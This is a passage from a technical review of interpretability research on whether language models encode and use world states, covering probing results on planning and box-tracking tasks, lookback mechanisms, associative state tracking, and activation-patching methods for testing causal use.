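| Next object to handle | 11.55 | 79.60 | 36.91 | 3.45 |
| Where that object is | 17.51 | 91.71 | 59.73 | 53.87 |

Fine-tuning made most of the goal-oriented facts much easier to read and barely affected the others. Li, Cao and Cheung report gains of roughly 40 to 70 points for the agent's location, the containers still to visit and the next object's location, and of less than 5 points for object locations and container names. Their full results for the four models range more widely, from 40 to 81 points for the first group and from −7 to +6 for the second. The pattern was the same on Cook, where the fine-tuned Llama 2 13B had a recovery rate of 99.13 per cent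 for the agent's location and 10.06 per cent for the contents of the rooms.

Stronger pretraining had a similar effect. The recovery rate for the agent's location rose from 3.67 per cent in Pythia to 57.15 in Phi-3-mini and 75.73 in Phi-3-medium, while the rate for the current contents stayed between 6 and 9. Container names are an exception, because their recovery rate also rose, from 17.82 to 31.35 and then 39.61, even though they have no bearing on the task. The researchers acknowledge that the models do not discard the names entirely.

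The high scores for the next object and its location are the least surprising part of the result. The probes read the hidden state that the model uses to write its next action, and the object and its location specify that action. These two facts therefore probably don't meet Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's condition for an emergent world model.

The list of containers still to visit is better evidence of planning, because it extends past the next action. Its recovery rate rose from zero to 58.71 per cent, but this figure averages over all the stops, and the first stop largely determines the next action. Separate scores for the later stops would show how far ahead the model's record goes.

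Another goal-oriented fact, which objects the agent is currently holding, does not fit the conclusion. The researchers count it among the facts that the probes recovered, but on Gripper its recovery rate was close to 30 per cent in every model, including Pythia, and fine-tuning did not raise it consistently. The agent seems to be empty-handed in all of the researchers' printed Gripper examples, so probes that usually answered "nothing" could have produced this score.

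### Locations that are stored elsewhere

Li, Cao and Cheung next looked for the missing locations in the fine-tuned Llama 2 13B's hidden states at the mentions of each object. They averaged these states over every mention of the object in the text and trained a probe on the average. They also trained a second probe on the average together with the last hidden state, which is a form of conditional probing.

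| Fact | Mentions alone | Mentions and last hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the containers | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Current contents | 95.71 | 93.32 |
| Desired contents | 95.18 | 93.01 |
| Objects at the agent's container | 42.46 | 92.11 |

A small probe could read the objects' locations almost perfectly from the model's hidden states at the words for the objects, but not from those at the end of the prompt. A model that processes text left to right can still attend to those earlier hidden states while it generates its plan. The main result is therefore about what information the model carries to the end of the prompt, and the claim that it "discards" the locations goes too far.

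The last row of the table has two possible explanations. The researchers suggest that the model combined each object's location with the agent's to work out which objects were within reach. Alternatively, the probe could have done this itself. The average over an object's mentions supplied the object's location, the last hidden state supplied the agent's, and the probe only had to check whether they matched. Its inputs also included the entry-by-entry products and differences of the two vectors, which make this comparison easier.

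This also weakens the contrast between 90.86 per cent for objects within reach and 7.84 per cent for the contents of containers. The main experiment used vectors averaged over mentions for objects within reach, which already contained the locations, but plain word vectors for the contents, which did not. In both cases, the researchers chose the kind of vector to which the last hidden state added the most. When the probes were given the same kind of vector, they scored 92.11 and 93.32 per cent.

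The result for the next object to handle is easier to interpret because its probe used plain word vectors, so the information that the letter comes next had to come from the last hidden state.

It is also unclear how much tracking the locations required. In the printed Gripper examples, the agent has at most moved along the row, so every object is still where the opening description put it. If these examples are typical, the 95.71 per cent mostly reflects whether the model connected each object with its stated container. Separate scores for objects that had moved would settle this.

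### Locations and dynamics are different things

Li, Cao and Cheung infer from the low scores for contents that the models mostly omit the information needed to work out the world's dynamics. But dynamics are rules, such as "grabbing an object removes it from its container", that apply to facts such as an object's location. After fine-tuning, Llama 2 13B's predictions followed the rules of the task 96.54 per cent of the time, up from 62.41 per cent. A model could encode the rules well without encoding every object's location at the last token.

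A theorem gives a reason to look for dynamics in a model's behaviour as well as in a single hidden state. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that can achieve many different goals, including sequences of up to *n* subgoals and choices between two such sequences. Suppose that, on every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Then anybody who can observe its choices can estimate the probability *P* that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

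√(2*P*(1 − *P*)/((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a coin-flip transition (*P* = 0.5), a perfect agent and *n* = 51, the error is at most √(0.5/50) = 0.1. In a world like RePlace, where every *P* is 0 or 1, the bound is zero. The method presents the agent with pairs of goals and uses its choices to infer which goal the agent is more likely to achieve. It uses no probe, so it can succeed even if the rules are spread across the network's weights.

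Richens and colleagues also prove that this result does not hold for agents that only pursue immediate outcomes, whose choices need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. The fine-tuned RePlace models fall between the two cases because they plan several steps ahead, but only for one kind of goal, a final arrangement of objects. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that they contain the dynamics, though they may contain them despite the low probe scores.

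### Two checks in the appendices

If models keep the information their goal requires, a probe should be able to recover a previously irrelevant property once the task makes it relevant. Li, Cao and Cheung tested this with ColorGripper, a task in which the goal specifies each object's colour and the agent can paint objects within reach. The agent must paint an object a different colour from its current one, so it needs to know which colours a nearby object does not have. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 13B on the original task and another on ColorGripper.

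| Fact | Trained on Gripper | Trained on ColorGripper |
|---|---|---|
| Colours that a nearby object does not have | 0.00 | 37.70 |
| Colour of each object | 0.00 | 1.92 |

This is some of the best evidence in the study, because the kind of fact stayed the same while its relevance changed. But the increase was moderate, and the probe still missed much of what the agent would need to paint legally. The near-zero score for each object's colour fits the researchers' account, since an object at the far end of the row does not affect whether the agent can paint now.

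Models trained only on efficient plans need to learn little about the rest of the world, so for the other check the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on plans with random legal detours. The table shows the average recovery rate for facts at each level.

| Level | Efficient plans | Plans with detours |
|---|---|---|
| Full state | 28.5 | 25.5 |
| Dynamics-preserving | 30.6 | 27.4 |
| Value-preserving | 73.0 | 63.3 |
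| Policy-preserving | 87.8 | 72.1 |

Detours made the facts at every level harder to read. The first two averages are inflated because they include the agent's location, which is also required at the value-preserving level. Without the agent's location and the objects currently held, the dynamics-preserving facts average about 8 per cent for the model trained on efficient plans.

### Does it reconcile the earlier results?

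Li, Cao and Cheung argue that their finding explains why earlier studies disagreed. On their account, probes found the discs in Othello-GPT and the obstacles in Jin and Rinard's robot programs because the networks' tasks required this information. Kim and Schuster got poor results for objects in boxes, they argue, because the goal did not require the objects' status.

The first half of this is plausible, but the second does not fit Kim and Schuster's experiment. The correct answer there was the contents of a box, so even the coarsest abstraction had to include them. Leaving out irrelevant detail therefore does not explain why some models failed.

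The success of Li, Nye and Andreas's beaker probes has two simpler explanations. Nearly all the probes' correct answers came from the cases that Kim and Schuster called trivial, and the probes read the hidden states at the description of each beaker. In RePlace, the recovery rate for current contents was 7.84 per cent at the end of the prompt and 95.71 per cent at the mentions, which suggests how much the reading position matters.

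Tang and colleagues also found this pattern in the box task, which involves no planning, so a model doesn't need a planning goal to show it. They attribute the pattern to the model collecting information when a question calls for it, which could explain the missing locations in RePlace equally well.

### Planning studies since then

All the RePlace models date from 2023 or 2024, and the texts come from templates. Two studies from 2026 examine related questions in other models and tasks, but neither repeats RePlace.

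The closer of the two is in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* by Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026). They fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, a 2024 language model, to write plans for stacking blocks and for delivering packages by plane. Linear probes classified proposed actions as valid or invalid almost perfectly, but they were much less consistent at recovering the state of the world. In the block task, they detected whether the robot arm was empty but did poorly at identifying which block was on which. In the delivery task, the packages' locations were the hardest to recover.

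These results resemble those of RePlace, but relevance to the goal is a less convincing explanation here, because a planner has to know which block is on which to unstack them. Emami and colleagues suggest that uneven labels are partly responsible, since most pairs of blocks are not stacked on each other at any moment. Their probing data also came from only 166 plans per task, which leaves few positive examples of each fact.

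The experiment also compared kinds of training data by ranking all possible next actions at a random step in each plan by the probability the model gave them. After training on random walks, in which the agent takes any valid action and wherever it ends up becomes the goal, the model ranked every valid action above every invalid one in 80 per cent of block plans and 82 per cent of delivery plans. After training on efficient plans, it did so in 9 and 4 per cent respectively. RePlace measured something different, so its result for detours may not contradict this one, although it appears to. The probes for valid actions scored close to perfect after either kind of training, so random walks mainly changed which actions the model was likely to write.

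In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a more recent open model from OpenAI that reasons in writing before it acts. They gave it a grid written as text and asked it to walk to a goal square. Two-layer probes applied to hidden states from just before the reasoning began identified the contents of each square about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 39.1 per cent for linear probes. The probes usually placed the agent and the goal within two steps of their true positions but recovered the walls in less detail.

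During the reasoning, the probes' accuracy on the map fell from 75 to 60 per cent, while a separate probe's accuracy on the next move rose from 40.31 to 53.92 per cent, against 25 per cent for guessing. Longer plans became harder to decode, as the probe got the next four moves right in 13 per cent of cases before the reasoning and 9 per cent after it. This model had no fine-tuning on the task, so the shift towards the next action is not just a product of RePlace's training. But a model's final hidden states may also contain less of the map because the model can still attend to the grid in the text.

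None of the three probing studies edited the hidden states to see whether the plans would change. Li, Cao and Cheung say they cannot be sure the models use the abstractions they found. Emami and colleagues and Arghal and colleagues express the same reservation about their own results.

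## Where in the text and the network should the probe look?

In RePlace, probes recovered nearly all the information about the containers' contents at the words for the objects, but almost none at the end of the prompt. Probing only the end would have missed this information.

A transformer can attend to the hidden states at earlier tokens, so it doesn't have to carry the whole world state forward in one vector. A recurrent network does, because everything it remembers about the text is in the state it passes from one token to the next. If that state contained nothing about the key's location, the network would have lost that information. In a transformer, the location might still be in the hidden state at the word "key", 40 tokens back. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, point out that such lookups also remove any pressure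 on a transformer to compress the past into a summary.

A failed probe at one token and layer therefore shows only that this kind of probe could not read the state there. To conclude more, researchers need to know where the state should appear if the model tracks it.

### Four hypotheses about the boxes

Tang and colleagues set out competing hypotheses about how language models solve Kim and Schuster's box task, and the probing results each hypothesis predicts. Each text in the task ends with an unfinished sentence, such as "Box 1 contains the", that the model must complete.

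| Hypothesis | Predicted result at the last token |
|---|---|
| The model updates the whole world state as it reads | Probes can tell which box holds each object, whichever box the question is about |
| The model gathers only what the question requires | Probes can tell what is in the queried box, but not where everything else is |
| The model applies the relevant operations one by one in successive layers | The box's earlier contents are readable in earlier layers than its final contents |
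| The model combines the relevant operations in parallel | The earlier contents are readable in about the same layers as the final contents, but less accurately |

Tang and colleagues ran their main experiments on CodeLlama-13B, a model from 2023. They used Gemma-2-2B as a check on single operations and Llama-3.1-70B as a check on texts with several operations. They also reworded the opening description from "Box 1 contains the peach" to "The peach is in Box 1", so the models could not answer by finding the question's words earlier in the text and copying what came next.

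### One box or all seven?

In CodeLlama-13B, the probes for the whole state stayed below 30 per cent on mentioned objects but beat chance, which was about 12 per cent. The probes for the queried box came close to 90 per cent, where chance was 50 per cent. A third set of probes could detect whether the text had mentioned an object. The last token therefore carried information about which objects existed, but this information was not sorted by box. Llama-3.1-70B gave a similar result.

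The 90 per cent accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because most mentioned objects are not in the queried box. If a text mentions nine objects and three are in Box 1, a probe that always answers "no" is right 67 per cent of the time. Precision and recall are more informative. Precision is the share of reported objects that are really in the box, and recall is the share of objects in the box that the probes find. Tang and colleagues report both in an appendix, where they also test whether the models record a box's contents at the point in the text where an operation changes them.

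| Model and token probed | Accuracy on mentioned objects | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B, box number in an operation | 88% | 29% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, box number in an operation | 85% | 51% | 15% |
| CodeLlama-13B, box number in the question | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| CodeLlama-13B, last token | 89% | 63% | 57% |

Accuracy is almost the same in the first and last rows, but precision is more than four times as high at the last token. This supports the view that the model assembles the contents of a box only when the text requires them.

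The negative result for the operations is weaker than the one for the last token. Tang and colleagues probed the operations only at the final layer, because probes on the last token of the text had done best near there. But the best layer can differ between tokens. In the same model, a different set of probes at the operations worked best around layers 5 to 10.

Another doubt is that a model may lack a record of the whole state because it is bad at tracking, rather than because it works out a box's contents only after reading the question. Without worked examples, CodeLlama-13B gave the exact contents of non-empty boxes between 2 and 29 per cent of the time, depending on how many operations had affected the box. Llama-3.1-70B scored between 26 and 56 per cent on all boxes without examples, and between 57 and 91 per cent with two. The probing experiments used prompts without examples. Repeating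 the whole-state probes on Llama-3.1-70B with worked examples would help to separate the two explanations, although other tests in the study suggest that examples can change how a model does the task.

### Do the layers update the box step by step?

A model that works out the state only after reading the question could still go through the operations in order, in successive layers at the last token. To test this, Tang and colleagues trained probes to read what the queried box had contained at earlier points in the text, using only texts where the model answered the question correctly.

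| Event | Contents of Box 1 |
|---|---|
| Opening description | Peach |
| Put the watch into Box 1 | Peach, watch |
| Remove the jar from Box 2 | Peach, watch |
| Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1 | Peach, watch, apple |

If the model applied the operations in order, a probe should find "peach" alone first, then "peach, watch", then all three objects. If it combined them in parallel, the hidden states would contain only the final contents, but probes for earlier contents would still partly succeed because the lists overlap. The text mentions nine objects. Someone who assumed Box 1 always held its final contents would be right about eight of them one step earlier and seven of them in the opening description.

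The results matched the parallel prediction. In both CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B, probes for a box's earlier contents did not peak in earlier layers, regardless of how many operations had affected the box.

### Looking back for the answer

If a model assembles an answer only when asked, it must have stored the parts where it can retrieve them. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced this process in Llama-3-70B, using short stories in which two people each fill a container with a drink, followed by a question about what one of them believes a container holds. For example, Bob might fill a bottle with beer and Carla a cup with coffee, and the question would be what Carla believes the cup contains.

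1. In layers 20 to 34, the hidden states at the names and containers include a marker for order of appearance. Bob and the bottle come first, Carla and the cup second.
2. In layers 33 to 38, the hidden state at "coffee" contains the markers for Carla and the cup, as well as a marker for coffee as the second drink.
3. The question gives the last token its own copies of the markers for Carla and the cup. Attention matches these with the markers stored at "coffee" and brings back "second drink".
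4. The last token holds "second drink" from layer 34 to layer 52. Between layers 52 and 56, attention uses this marker to fetch the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each such retrieval a lookback. To test the last step, they replaced the last token's hidden state with the one from another story, where the answer was tea and tea was the first drink. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea". Between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories, because the copied state contained "first drink" and the first drink in the original story was beer.

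At the last token in layer 45, a probe for "first" or "second" would succeed, but a probe for the name of the drink would therefore probably fail, even though the model has already determined which drink to report. Prakash and colleagues suggest that models learn this method because they process a story before they receive the question about it. Storing facts in a form that is easy to find is more efficient than working out every possible answer in advance.

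Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, found the same kind of marker in models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. The texts were lists of facts, such as what each of four people eats. Zhou replaced the hidden state after one question with the hidden state from a question about a different list. If that other question was about the third fact, the model tended to answer with the third fact of the original list. This happened in 80.9 per cent of cases in Qwen, 72.0 per cent in Gemma and 51.3 per cent in Llama. The marker reflected the order of the facts, not the names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", the hidden state for a question about Carol resembled those for questions about other second facts, although hers is the third name.

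No event in either study's texts makes an earlier fact false, so lookbacks of this kind explain how a model finds a stated fact but not how it handles a fact that is no longer true.

### How the models remove an object

Tracking an object put into a box requires little more than this kind of lookup. Tang and colleagues found that the attention heads that retrieve an object from the opening description only partly overlap with those that retrieve one added later. Both sets pass order information through the same parts of the hidden state. Tracking removal is harder because the removed object is still in the text, where a lookup can find it.

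When a text says that an object was removed from a box, CodeLlama-13B marks the object for suppression. Tang and colleagues first compared the model's predictions with and without a "remove" sentence, and found that adding it made the removed object less likely relative to the other objects, even when the question was about a different box. They then trained probes to classify each pair of an object and a box as "never there", "there" or "removed". The probes could decode this label at both the object and the box number in the sentence describing the removal.

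Erasing the directions that the probes used showed which of these places mattered. Erasing them at the object made the model list the removed object again. Erasing them at the box number had no such effect, although the probes were more accurate there. The signal the model used was attached to the object alone, so it did not specify which box the object had left.

This shortcut always works in the original dataset, where each object is in only one box at a time. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would fail in three new situations and wrote 300 texts for each. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object.

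| Situation | Example | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object was never in the named box | The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes hold the same kind of object | Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| The object returns | Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

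The second situation is the clearest test. The instruction in the first is impossible to follow, so a reader might reasonably assume the writer had named the wrong box. In the third, the prediction failed for the larger model, which must have some way of letting a later "put" override an earlier removal. Erasing the tag restored the missing object in 59 to 74 per cent of failures in the first two situations. It helped CodeLlama-13B in only 24 per cent of failures in the third, where the model also has to get the order of events right.

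### Networks that combine changes across layers

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found a different method in networks trained to give the order of three or five objects after each step in a series of rearrangements. Before probing, they worked out how much of the answer a linear probe should be able to read at each layer under four possible algorithms. In the table, *l* is the layer and *T* is the number of steps.

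| Algorithm | How it works | Share of the *T* states readable at layer *l* |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Applies one more step in each layer | *l*/*T* |
| Parallel | Works out every state in a fixed number of layers | All, from some fixed layer on |
| Associative | Combines neighbouring steps, then combines the results | 2ˡ/*T*, up to 100% |
| Parity-associative | Finds whether the total number of swaps is even or odd, then works out the rest as above | As above, but "even or odd" is readable early |

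The associative algorithm works because the steps can be grouped in any way as long as their order is kept. A network can combine steps 3 and 4 into a single rearrangement before it has computed the result of steps 1 and 2. For 100 steps, a sequential network would need about 100 layers, while an associative one would need seven (2⁷ = 128). At layer 5, a probe should be able to read 5 per cent of the states in the sequential network and 32 per cent in the associative one.

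Li, Guo and Andreas generated a million sequences of 100 steps and trained versions of Pythia and GPT-2 on most of them. Probe accuracy rose roughly exponentially with depth, as both associative algorithms predict. In some networks, but not others, probes could also read "even or odd" from early layers. Swapping hidden states between runs supported this division between networks. None of the networks showed signs of the sequential or the fully parallel algorithm. Li, Guo and Andreas caution that these patterns are necessary for an algorithm but do not prove that a network uses it.

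Tang and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because the objects in the box texts have names. "Put the watch into Box 1" names the watch, so a model can find it later by attending to the earlier text. A step in the permutation task specifies only positions, such as moving the first object to the fourth place. To identify the object, the network has to combine the step with what came before. If named objects make incremental tracking unnecessary, a model is less likely to learn it.

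This is plausible but untested, and the studies differ in other ways. The permutation networks were trained to report the state after every step, which required the state at every token. The language models had no such training and were asked about only one box, at the end of each text. Kim and Schuster's operation "Move the contents of Box 2 to Box 6", which names no objects, could help distinguish the explanations. If the names explain the difference, language models that succeed on such texts should show more signs of combining operations.

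The results also conflict less than they seem to. In an associative network, the last token holds the combined effect of the last two steps, then the last four, and so on, but never the earlier states, so probes for a box's earlier contents would fail there too. Tang and colleagues' probe results are therefore evidence against step-by-step updating, but not against combining operations in groups. Their better evidence for direct retrieval is the path they traced from the phrase that introduces an object to the question.

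### Choosing tokens and layers

A study should probe at least the mentions of each object and place, the end of each event, and the last token before an answer. It should probe every layer at these positions, because the state may move between layers. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) explain in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* that if each new state depends on the previous state and the current token, the network can compute it only in a deeper layer than the one holding the previous state. If a story moves a key twice, the key's location might be at layer 10 after the first move and at layer 14 after the second. A probe trained on layer 10 at the end of every sentence would then appear to show that the model had stopped tracking the key.

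The state may also be spread over several layers. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on sequences in which two random bits determine every third bit. A linear probe could recover the correct beliefs about the hidden process from all the layers together, but not from the final layer alone. Different beliefs can lead to the same prediction for the next token, so the network may merge them before it produces its output.

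Combining layers at a single token is safer than combining tokens, because a probe that sees several tokens can track the world state itself. Liu found that a decoder that carried information from sentence to sentence scored between 97.2 and 98.7 per cent on five language models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters. The smallest model did as well as one 14 times its size, as one would expect if the decoder did most of the tracking. Researchers who combine tokens should therefore also run the same probe on the input embeddings.

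The question also needs to come before the text in some trials and after it in others. In the box texts, the relevant box was not identified until the end, so the model could not track that box alone. If the question came first, the model could update that box's contents after each operation. The question's position can also change which tokens carry the relevant information. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared base models with further-trained versions by copying hidden states between them. When the question followed the text, the hidden states after the text accounted for much or all of the difference between the models. When the question came first, they accounted for all of it in one of four comparisons and for 42 to 49 per cent in the others.

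| Timing of the question | If the model tracks everything | If it tracks only what it needs | If it waits until it has to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the events | All boxes readable after each event | Queried box readable after each event | Queried box readable only at the answer |
| After the events | All boxes readable after each event | Queried box readable only after the question | Queried box readable only after the question |

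Only the first row distinguishes the last two possibilities. A text with no question would also help distinguish them, since a model that tracks everything should still encode all the boxes.

Finally, a study needs separate probes for the whole state, for the part that determines the answer, and for what remains. *Towards Computational Provenance* (2026) describes a design of this kind for small transformers. It fixes 20 combinations of layer and token in advance and probes for a state with 16 possible values. The values form eight pairs, and the two values in each pair, such as 3 and 11, lead to the same answer. If a model kept only what the answer requires, a probe could identify the pair every time but the exact value only half the time. Guessing would identify the exact value only 6 per cent of the time, so a score of 50 per cent could be mistaken for evidence that the model represents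 the whole state. A separate probe for which member of the pair is present would prevent this mistake, because it would score no better than chance.

### Is a state assembled on demand a world model?

Mozer and colleagues distinguish looking up earlier tokens from maintaining a state that changes with the world. Teoh and colleagues make the second idea precise with the concept of a belief state, a summary **b** of the text so far that satisfies

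E[*f*(future text) | **b**] = E[*f*(future text) | whole text so far]

for every bounded function *f* of the future text. Somebody who had the summary would gain nothing by rereading the text. The last token's hidden state in the box task fails this test if it contains only the queried box, because the next question may be about another one.

The definition of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg is more lenient, because it allows researchers to choose any internal space and does not require the state to exist before a question. Under this definition, a model that assembled the correct contents of any box on request could have a world model of that box when it answers. But the evidence is weakest at that point, because the model is about to write those contents, so they may not meet the condition for an emergent world model.

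One could instead treat the hidden states at all the tokens together as the representation. They would then record changes to the world but not its current state, much as a ledger lists deposits and withdrawals but not the balance. If the record is accurate, nothing is lost by computing the current state only when it is needed. CodeLlama-13B's record is not accurate in this sense, because it registers that somebody removed a pill without effectively registering from which box. The delay is therefore a weaker objection to calling these hidden states a world model than the errors that appear when the model combines the changes.

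The box results show at most that models represent the part of the world state that the question is about, but they do not show that transformers are incapable of representing more. Teoh and colleagues propose training a transformer to predict its own next hidden state from the current one and the next token, as well as predicting the next token. They prove that if the network does both perfectly, its final-layer hidden state must be a belief state. Researchers could train two otherwise identical models on box texts, one with this extra objective and one without, and apply the same whole-state probes to the last token of each. If the probes succeeded on the first model and failed on the second, that would show that they can detect a complete state when one is there.

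## How can one show that the model uses the state it encodes?

In the box task, probes decoded the label "removed" most accurately at the box number, but CodeLlama-13B used only the label at the object. An accurate probe is therefore not enough to show what a model uses.

### Why a model can ignore what a probe reads

Suppose one entry of the hidden state, *x*, is +1 when the key is in Box A and −1 when it is in Box B. A probe can read the key's location from *x* perfectly. But if every later layer multiplies *x* by zero, changing *x* will never change the output.

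Real networks have many such blind spots. The MLP in each transformer layer expands the hidden state into a longer vector, then compresses it with a table of weights *W*. If the longer vector has 20,000 entries and the hidden state has 5,000, at least 15,000 independent directions **v** satisfy *W***v** = 0. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) point out in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the longer vector's component along such a direction can differ clearly between two texts and still have no effect on the output.

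### Three kinds of edit

Researchers can swap part of a hidden state between two texts, add a direction to it, or erase a direction from it.

A swap is usually called activation patching or an interchange intervention. Makelov and colleagues illustrate it with landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the hidden state at a chosen token and layer.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace the hidden state at that place with the saved one.
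3. Check whether the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome".

A whole hidden state contains much besides the location, so researchers often swap only the component along one direction **v** of length 1. If *h* is the original hidden state and *s* the saved one, the edited state is

*h*′ = *h* + (**v** · *s* − **v** · *h*)**v**.

Adding a direction gives *h*′ = *h* + α**v**, as in the simpler Othello edits.

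Erasing the direction **v** from a hidden state *h* gives *h*′ = *h* − (**v** · (*h* − *h̄*))**v**, where *h̄* is the average hidden state. Every text's hidden state then has the same value along **v**, so a probe that reads only **v** can no longer distinguish the key's locations.

| Edit | Prediction to fix beforehand | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | The output changes to fit the state in the other text | Swap with a text that has different words but the same state; check answers about other objects |
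| Add | The output changes to fit the state that **v** stands for | Add random directions of the same length; check answers about other objects |
| Erase | Answers that depend on the state get worse, and others do not | Make equally large edits along random directions; check unrelated tasks |

Erasing the encoded state gives the weakest evidence that the model uses it, because almost any damage to a network makes its answers worse. With a swap or an addition, researchers can predict one particular new answer, which random damage would rarely produce.

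Random edits used as a control must be as large as the edit that erases the probe direction. In a hidden state of 5,000 entries, a random direction accounts on average for only 1/5,000 of the squared length. Erasing it would hardly change the hidden state, so the probe direction might seem important just because erasing it was a bigger edit.

### A swap in the box example

These two texts differ in one word:

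> **Base text:** The key and the cup are in Box A, and the coin is in Box B. Move the key to Box B. Move the contents of Box A to Box C.

> **Source text:** The key and the cup are in Box A, and the coin is in Box B. Move the cup to Box B. Move the contents of Box A to Box C.

After the second sentence, the key is in Box B in the base text and Box A in the source text. At the second full stop, the researchers have a probe direction for the key's location. They replace the base run's component along that direction with the source run's, let the model read the third sentence, and ask it where the key is.

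| Answer | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Box B | The edit had no effect |
| Box A | The edit changed the answer, but the model did not apply the third sentence to the edited location |
| Box C | The model applied the third sentence to the edited location |

The predicted answer is "Box C". The swapped component cannot contain this answer, because the model computed the hidden state before reading the third sentence, so the model must work it out after the edit. The cup should still end up in Box C and the coin in Box B. Swapping with a text that says "Put the key into Box B" should leave the answer at "Box B".

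If the answer stays "Box B", the model may still use a record of the key's location, because it can attend to tokens that the researchers did not edit. They can check this by swapping whole hidden states at more and more tokens. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that swapping the hidden states at every token of a layer between texts of equal length exactly reproduces the output for the source text. This gives researchers the full effect to compare narrower edits against, but it does not show how the model encodes the key's location.

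### Adding spatial directions

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) added directions to the hidden states of Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta. Their texts combined 61 objects and six relations in sentences such as "The mug is above the table." Linear probes identified the relation perfectly at all three layers tested. However, the text states the relation, so the probes may have detected only a trace of the word.

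The researchers also found that probe directions for opposite relations pointed in opposite ways, as they would on a map. This was much clearer after they reduced the directions to three dimensions. On a scale where 1 means exact opposites, "in front" and "behind" scored 0.995 in the reduced space at layer 24, but only 0.11 in the full hidden state.

They intervened by adding one of the six directions at the last token, then asked the model where the object was. The intervention counted as a success if the answer named the added direction.

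| Direction added | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Above | 100 |
| Below | 100 |
| Left | 100 |
| Right | 79 |
| In front | 62 |
| Behind | 5 |

The overall success rate was 74.3 per cent. Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it spans several tokens, but this does not explain why "behind", a single word, did far worse.

They conclude that the model uses the spatial representation when it generates text. The edits affect the answer, but they may only make the word "above" more likely, without changing any encoded position. The study reports no random-direction control, though such a control would not settle this point. A better test would be to edit the mug's position to be above the table and then ask where the table is relative to the mug. The model should answer "below" if it uses an encoded layout, and "above" again if the edit only makes that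 word more likely.

### A map that models rarely use

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call encoded information "inert" in a given context if it plays no causal role in the model's response. They studied maps that a model could learn only from its prompt. Each map was a line of 16 or 25 places or a 4 × 4 or 5 × 5 grid, with an unrelated common word for each place. The prompt listed the words along a random walk for grids and random pairs of neighbours for lines.

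Lepori and colleagues tested OLMo-2-13B and three sizes of Gemma 3, all with openly available weights. They averaged each word's hidden states over the latest part of the text and compared the averages. As the text grew longer, the hidden states of words for neighbouring places generally became more similar, and distances between hidden states came to match distances on the map.

They first asked the models to name a possible next word in the walk, using 1,000 assignments of words to places for each model and map. The models did this reliably when the walk was part of their own unfinished response, but struggled when the same walk was in the user's message, which put a few formatting tokens between the walk and the answer. The models encoded the map about equally well in both cases, and longer walks did not help.

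The other task, adaptive world modelling, required the model to apply a new rule to the map. After the walk, the model received examples that paired each word with, for instance, the word two steps below it, and then a word whose partner it had to name. All the models did poorly. Their best results on grids were about 40 per cent, for one-step and two-step rules on the 4 × 4 grid.

Even with a score of 40 per cent, the model may be making little use of the map. For the one-step rule, choosing at random among a word's neighbours in the walk would score 33.3 per cent. The two-step rule allows only eight pairs on this grid, and each of the 16 words appears in exactly one of them. Six example pairs and the question use 13 words, so guessing among the other three would also score 33.3 per cent.

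The models could often learn the rule itself. When the prompt gave the coordinates of every word, some scored above 75 per cent on the 4 × 4 grid. Lepori and colleagues found that the models' hidden states for the words reflected the map less well in the examples than in the walk, which suggests the models were not transferring the map to the new task.

The reasoning models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The Gemini models were almost perfect when given the coordinates.

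The study did not edit any hidden states, so its evidence that the model does not use the maps is indirect. The similarity between neighbouring words may also have a simpler explanation. Words that are neighbours on the map appear next to each other in the walk, and attention mixes information from nearby tokens, so their hidden states could become similar even if the model had no usable map.

### When worked problems help

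*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* tested whether worked problems would help models use such maps. The main experiments used Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The words were fruits, the maps had five shapes, and the model had to name the fruit two steps to the right. Before each question, the prompt contained 0 to 32 worked problems, each with its own walk, example pairs and correct answer. Every worked problem put the fruits in different places, so the model could not copy a location from one problem to the next.

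Accuracy rose with demonstrations for every model and map, even when the demonstrations used maps of other shapes. Among closed models told to answer without explanation, GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80 per cent with 32 demonstrations.

The improvement did not come from a map that was easier to decode. For the smallest model on the 4 × 4 grid, a layer-20 probe for neighbouring places scored 0.78 without demonstrations and 0.76 with 16, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

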